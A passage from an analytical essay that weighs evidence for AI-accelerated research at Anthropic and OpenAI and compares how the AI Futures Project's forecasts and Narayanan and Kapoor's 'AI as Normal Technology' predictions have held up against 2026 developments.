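| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small changes in this number evidently go with large changes in what a model can do. But nobody has a formula for predicting one from the other, so Pachocki's expectations for the last row are a guess based on experience.

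*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold figure is large partly because the earlier pace was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, human researchers may have done most of the work earlier, and the curve bends where OpenAI put that work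 to use. The faster pace would then last only until OpenAI had worked through the backlog.

OpenAI measured the loss on only a small set of its own code. It also changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which might affect comparisons between earlier and later models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

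### What loss leaves out

Loss measures how well a model predicts, but useful work takes more than prediction. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems, and they let it reason at length before answering. Neither lowers the underlying model's loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models therefore improved rapidly during the flat part of its curve.

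Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. The closed models at OpenAI and Anthropic may behave differently. If half of all progress came through pretraining, and that half became seven times faster while the rest stayed the same, overall progress would be four times faster.

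The Swedish outlet Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index has no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, so a model that predicts text better may not score much higher. Alternatively, benchmarks may be too easy to register all of the improvement. In either case, the sevenfold figure is not a reliable measure of research acceleration.

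The loss record also doesn't show why loss fell faster in 2026. Pachocki expects that AI could help bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Because he places this in the future, the 2026 fall is weak evidence that AI was already speeding up progress. But the record makes it less likely that Anthropic's speedup is an artefact of one company's benchmarks, because OpenAI's models also improved faster in 2026 on a measure that doesn't use test questions. It gives little support to METR's 80% figure.

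### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra considers METR's findings the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She starts from the premise that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. She estimates that software has to improve two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's contribution to it.

By the square-root rule from the economic models, a gain of that size takes four to nine times as much research labour. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, and after adjusting for this, Cotra estimates an uplift of perhaps tenfold. She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. She thinks hiring more researchers could probably never have achieved the same effect.

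In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds that this matches her own figure surprisingly well. But the polls are weak support for it, because staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Her figure also depends on research compute not having grown faster than usual. With Tadepalli's exponents, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if the supply of chips for experiments stays the same, but only 2.5 times the labour if the supply of chips also increases by a factor of 2.5.

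Cotra then argues that each improvement in AI could speed up the next. If acceleration compounds this way, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on whether acceleration does compound. A tenfold uplift today is evidence that AI is very useful to researchers, but not that the next model will raise the uplift faster than improvements get harder to find.

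### The sceptics' objections

Salvaggio accepts that the models have improved but thinks METR's measure is too narrow to show that they are improving themselves. The measure relies on problems with checkable answers, and companies use reinforcement learning to train models specifically to solve such problems.

METR makes a similar reservation, limiting its conclusion to well-specified tasks. But the timing makes it harder to attribute the speedup to reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Salvaggio says users noticed the effects of this training in early 2025, which falls within METR's comparison period. The training was already raising the earlier pace, so it can explain the change after October 2025 only if companies then began to get much more out of it.

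He also questions how long the speedup can last. AI agents at a company are usually copies of the same model, and he expects them to settle on a narrow range of ideas if they get no fresh input. This resembles Narayanan's worry that researchers who use the same AI will think alike. If both are right, progress should slow again as the agents use up the ideas they tend to have.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. Benchmark scores can be converted into an estimate of the longest task a model should complete with 80% reliability. For the same models, Naam finds that this estimate is 33 times longer than the tasks AI actually manages at OpenAI, and 41 times longer than those at Google. He also finds that the length of tasks AI manages at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than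 the benchmark trend predicts. That is only four months, and he has almost no data on Anthropic, where METR found the speedup. But if the pattern holds, the pace of progress on benchmarks could double with a much smaller change in what AI contributes to research.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's November 2026 essay on the "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks gives the same reason for caution. METR's result is consistent with their view, because it shows fast progress on the tasks where they expect it. The result fits less well with Narayanan's sequence from delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion, in which automating the research process comes before faster progress. At Anthropic, progress seems to have sped up while people were still running the research process, so the steps don't have to come in that order.

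### Telling a doubling from a loop

A one-time doubling in the pace of progress and a compounding loop look the same at first. Suppose Anthropic's index is now rising by 29 points a year. The table shows how many points it would gain if, over the next year, that pace smoothly halved, stayed constant or smoothly doubled.

| Time from now | Pace halves | Pace stays constant | Pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
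| 3 months | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| 6 months | 12.3 | 14.5 | 17.3 |
| 12 months | 20.9 | 29.0 | 41.8 |

After three months, even the slowest and fastest paths are only 1.2 points apart. That is too little to detect, since dprkay finds gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what are probably different versions of the same model. The difference would be barely visible after six months and obvious after a year. This test would work only if the benchmarks still left room for higher scores, and METR notes that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated. On nearly saturated benchmarks, a compounding loop could look like steady progress.

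The doubled pace in the middle column would last only if AI kept becoming more useful, unless growth in staff or chips sped up. A fixed boost from AI would speed up progress at first, but the pace would then drift back towards its old level as new ideas became harder to find. Another year at 29 points would therefore suggest that the feedback loop was working, though only strongly enough to offset diminishing returns.

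AI's contribution may have been rising. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. METR also thinks AI accounts for more of the speedup now than it did in late 2025. But if the overall pace has been steady since October 2025, as METR's straight line implies, then AI has partly been replacing other causes of acceleration. The 1.2 and 1.7 figures both rest on judgment, so the rise between them could be an error.

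Anthropic could get a better answer without waiting a year. It could randomly assign some teams to work with a year-old model, compare their results with those of teams using the newest one, and repeat this with each new generation. If the gap kept widening, the feedback would be getting stronger. It could also publish the estimates of algorithmic progress that it showed to METR, at least as ratios to earlier years, which would reveal little about how it made that progress.

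## How both sides' forecasts have fared

Within a week of METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates at least a year earlier. The major milestones it predicts are still in the future, so nobody can check those dates yet. But its revisions and both camps' smaller predictions give some idea of how well each camp understood automated AI research.

### Later, then earlier

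The dates in the table are medians, meaning that the forecaster saw an even chance of the milestone arriving by then. The strong AGI dates come from the joint article in Asterisk, and the others from the forecasters' own updates.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Third forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Larsen: 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Larsen: 2033 |
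| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead: January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Halstead: likely in 2027 |

The forecasters expect the Automated Coder first, then the Superhuman AI Researcher, then strong AGI, so comparing forecasts for different milestones can hide or exaggerate a change in someone's views. It hides a change in Lifland's case, because in August 2026 he expected the Automated Coder around the start of 2030, and in November he expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, at least two years before that.

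Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. It suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

The forecast dates moved later during 2025, partly because of events and partly because the forecasters improved their model. Lifland made the first changes in May in response to feedback, which lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not greatly" (Lifland and Jurkovic 2025, *Timelines Forecast*). In its December model, AI Futures Project moved its forecast for full coding automation several years later, largely because it expected less help from partly automated research. If METR is right about Anthropic, it should have raised its estimate of that help instead of lowering it.

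Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier again in April 2026, mainly because of METR's faster time-horizon trend and Kokotajlo's lower bar for an Automated Coder. They also cited sales of Claude Code, which was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting, in public and in private, that automated research would come even sooner than the forecasters thought.

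The August revision was smaller. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident after noticing that three ways of dating the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, gave nearly the same date. But the same person had chosen the inputs to all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have picked values that confirmed their views. Lifland's own forecast stayed later than the model's because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes and to understate shortages of data. His forecast was also later in 2025, when he gave 2030 for a superhuman coder and the model gave December 2028, and he now thinks his date looks more accurate.

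The medians also do not show how uncertain the forecasters were. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, according to Lifland and colleagues, so he had not ruled out an arrival in 2027.

Since August, the forecasters have also assumed that companies will develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, although some of the forecasters had not allowed for any. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI down, a missed date won't refute the forecast.

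### Reality against the scenario

*AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each measured quantity was moving compared with the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and they later raised this to 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories already gave 75% in February, so the choice of average changed the estimate about as much as five months of new data did. By August the range was 70% to 90%.

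The forecast of how much AI would speed up software research, which is the most relevant to the charge against Narayanan and Kapoor, did much worse than the average. The speedup was growing far more slowly than the scenario required, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its initial size. Then METR's report led Lifland and colleagues to conclude that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that reversal must reflect better measurement, since the forecasters had been guessing at a number that METR estimated from inside a company.

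The scenario's political predictions for mid-2026 fared badly. By August, as far as the forecasters knew, China had not consolidated its AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario's OpenBrain. The forecasters' largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

Kokotajlo's earlier year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), has the same pattern. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, while its political and cultural predictions mostly failed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his social ones were mostly wrong even about the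 direction of change, which he conceded.

This record is a reason to take the forecasters more seriously on what happens inside AI companies than on what happens to everyone else.

### How they reached 2027

In August, even the model's most aggressive settings gave less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-fold acceleration that the forecasters now infer from METR's report. This mismatch should make them doubt the model, but it should also make them doubt the measurement a little. Suppose they fully trusted the model, and a report like METR's would appear 80% of the time if the acceleration were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the acceleration was real would still be less than 25%. The forecasters' new dates depend on their decision to trust METR over their model, which is defensible because METR had seen evidence from inside Anthropic and the model had no track record.

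Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive.

| Method | SAR date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without rising further |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Self-reports are accurate and uplift grows exponentially |
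| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how automated its tasks are | Late 2027 | The ratings keep rising as they have, with no extra speed from automation |
| Extend the growing gain in research uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last, by a steadily growing factor |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Better software can drive an intelligence explosion without more chips |
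| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 | The model's structure is sound despite its failed prediction |

The two dates in the first row depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs. The earlier date in the fourth row assumes that AI was giving no meaningful help a year ago, so all of the speedup is recent. The February date becomes later if the model must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, because the rise from May to November is then slower than in most of the model's runs.

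Three of the methods count no further speedup from automation, and two of those still reach 2027. The forecast for SAR therefore requires the past year's trends to continue for another year, but not an intelligence explosion. That is a more modest claim than the post's heading about an explosion in 2027 suggests.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data about the same company. Anthropic's staff supplied the uplift figures, its models rated the tasks, and much of the rest relies on METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, or if its benchmarks overstate its models' abilities, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The task ratings also provide no trend in full autonomy to extrapolate, because none of the work had reached level 5 by August.

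The model is weakest on research taste. In the median run that matches the 1.7-fold acceleration, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The agents in the CRUX study didn't show that level of taste, since they abandoned promising ideas after tests on tiny datasets. Halstead had some evidence on the other side from P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results showed Claude Opus 5 matching human experts in research taste, but on tasks with checkable answers. The two camps disagree about whether AI's taste on such tasks carries over to open-ended research, and the model can't settle this because it infers taste from the pace of progress.

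The forecasters published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They say the modelling may contain errors, but these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks their revision goes in the right direction but a little too far. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028.

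### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor have given critics much less to grade. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, but did not try to quantify probabilities. Three of their predictions bear directly on automated research.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicted that automation of AI research would increase gradually, and so far it has. Forecasters on the other side also expected a continuous rise, so this result favours neither view.

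In September 2026 Narayanan predicted that automating even 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause "any kind of discontinuity". He bases this on the precedent of software engineering, where he also sees new problems with code quality and burnout. The prediction is untested, because no one has automated all the tasks of AI research, and it will be hard to score, because he doesn't say what would count as a discontinuity. METR found that Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast, which is a change in slope rather than a sudden jump. Without a stated threshold, a reader could call even ten times the old pace normal.

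Narayanan and Kapoor also expected the world in 2027 to be "pretty much like the world in 2025". This is their only prediction with a near date, and it can't show which camp is right, because Kokotajlo accepted it in his debate with Narayanan. The camps do differ on Narayanan and Kapoor's longer-range prediction, in Asterisk, that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

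The forecasters pressed for a picture of 2035 or 2045, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why the thesis doesn't come with one. It argues that such scenarios make sense only to someone who thinks technology drives events. It holds that people and institutions can still choose between radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, so the thesis is as much a recommendation as a prediction. The guide favors improving measurements of the present instead, because without better ones nobody can tell which forecast came true.

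That is a coherent reason for not naming the year in which AI will transform the economy, because the timing depends on laws and politics. It is a weaker reason for not forecasting how fast AI research will speed up over the next two years, which depends mostly on a few companies that have announced their plans. Narayanan and Kapoor could have given a range, as economists do for inflation even though it depends partly on central bankers' choices. Because they didn't, we can't say that METR's finding contradicts them, but they can't claim to have expected it either.

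One of the more specific predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* now looks doubtful. The paper predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams using simple software, because it argues that human experts already come close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on standard questions. The prediction still holds if AI's lead stays small, since the limit could be just above the best people. Alexander also notes that researchers still need to find out how well AI does on other kinds of question, such as how one event would change the chances of another. Still, forecasting involves judging uncertain evidence, which makes it closer to research than chess is, and AI caught up with the best human forecasters faster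 than almost anyone expected.

### The predictions they made together

In November 2025 the two camps agreed on several predictions, which give the fairest comparison because both signed the same words.

They expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would do this on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. That deadline hasn't arrived, but AI is well on the way. METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

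The two sides disagreed about how far AI's ability to replace programmers would lag behind its benchmark scores, not about the scores themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance that a model could beat people on a programming benchmark without being able to replace programmers, and Anthropic still employs engineers, which is consistent with that. The forecasters also expected a gap, but a smaller one.

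Another joint prediction, that AI in early 2029 would "not be able to independently discover new science", has probably failed already. In October 2026, less than a year after the prediction was made, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, though a mathematician guided the approach for much of that work.

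The article doesn't define "independently" or "science", so someone defending the prediction could say that people chose the problems, or that mathematics isn't science because it needs no experiments. But a person who solved an open problem after reading one paragraph about it would get credit for an independent discovery, and the kind of machine I. J. Good described would need to do this sort of work. The prediction remains open for biology or physics, where AI would have to wait for data from the world.

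The failure counts against both camps, since both expected less progress. The progress fits Narayanan and Kapoor's framework a little better than their forecast, because they had said that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and errors are harmless, as they are with a proof checker. The podcaster Patel (2026) draws the opposite lesson in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but after watching AI's progress in fields with checkable answers, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The analogy holds for the parts of AI research where a computer can easily score the result, but Epoch's InnovationEval suggests that many parts can't be scored that way.

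A third prediction, on which the authors agreed, was that partly automating AI research would not speed it up dramatically. But Anthropic's policy counts a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI as dramatic, and METR's estimates suggest the company is close to that. The prediction holds up better if AI's share of the speedup is nearer Tadepalli's estimate than METR's.

The authors also said that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Almost no result could refute a statement about what wouldn't surprise someone, so this one should count for little whether or not AI can book flights by then.

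### Faster research and a changed society

Both camps underestimated how far AI would get in 2026, as did many others. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The scenario that forecasters were backing away from in late 2025 was a better guide to what METR reported than their cautious medians from that time.

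This record supports the charge against Narayanan and Kapoor insofar as research automation rose quickly and was worth watching. The forecasters sometimes overestimated its pace and sometimes underestimated it, but they had made numerical predictions about a specific quantity, so they could tell when they were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor had no comparable way to tell if self-improvement was getting closer. In September 2025 they were still planning an early-warning system for AI agents, though a year later they were testing agents' research themselves.

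The record contains much less evidence about what would follow the automation of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence concerns the automation itself, whereas people who expect slow change usually dispute the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that excels at everything else. METR's report gives someone who already doubted that step no reason to change their mind. The forecasters' 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 therefore depends more on their model than their forecast for SAR does.

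Even that milestone describes what AI could do, and Mowshowitz separates the time until such a system exists from the time until it affects the physical world. If a company had one in December 2027, but law firms and hospitals kept hiring much as before until 2035, the forecasters would have been right about the technology and Narayanan and Kapoor right about diffusion. But Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong that nobody could build such a system in a laboratory, which is the claim they rely on when they say self-improvement isn't a crux.
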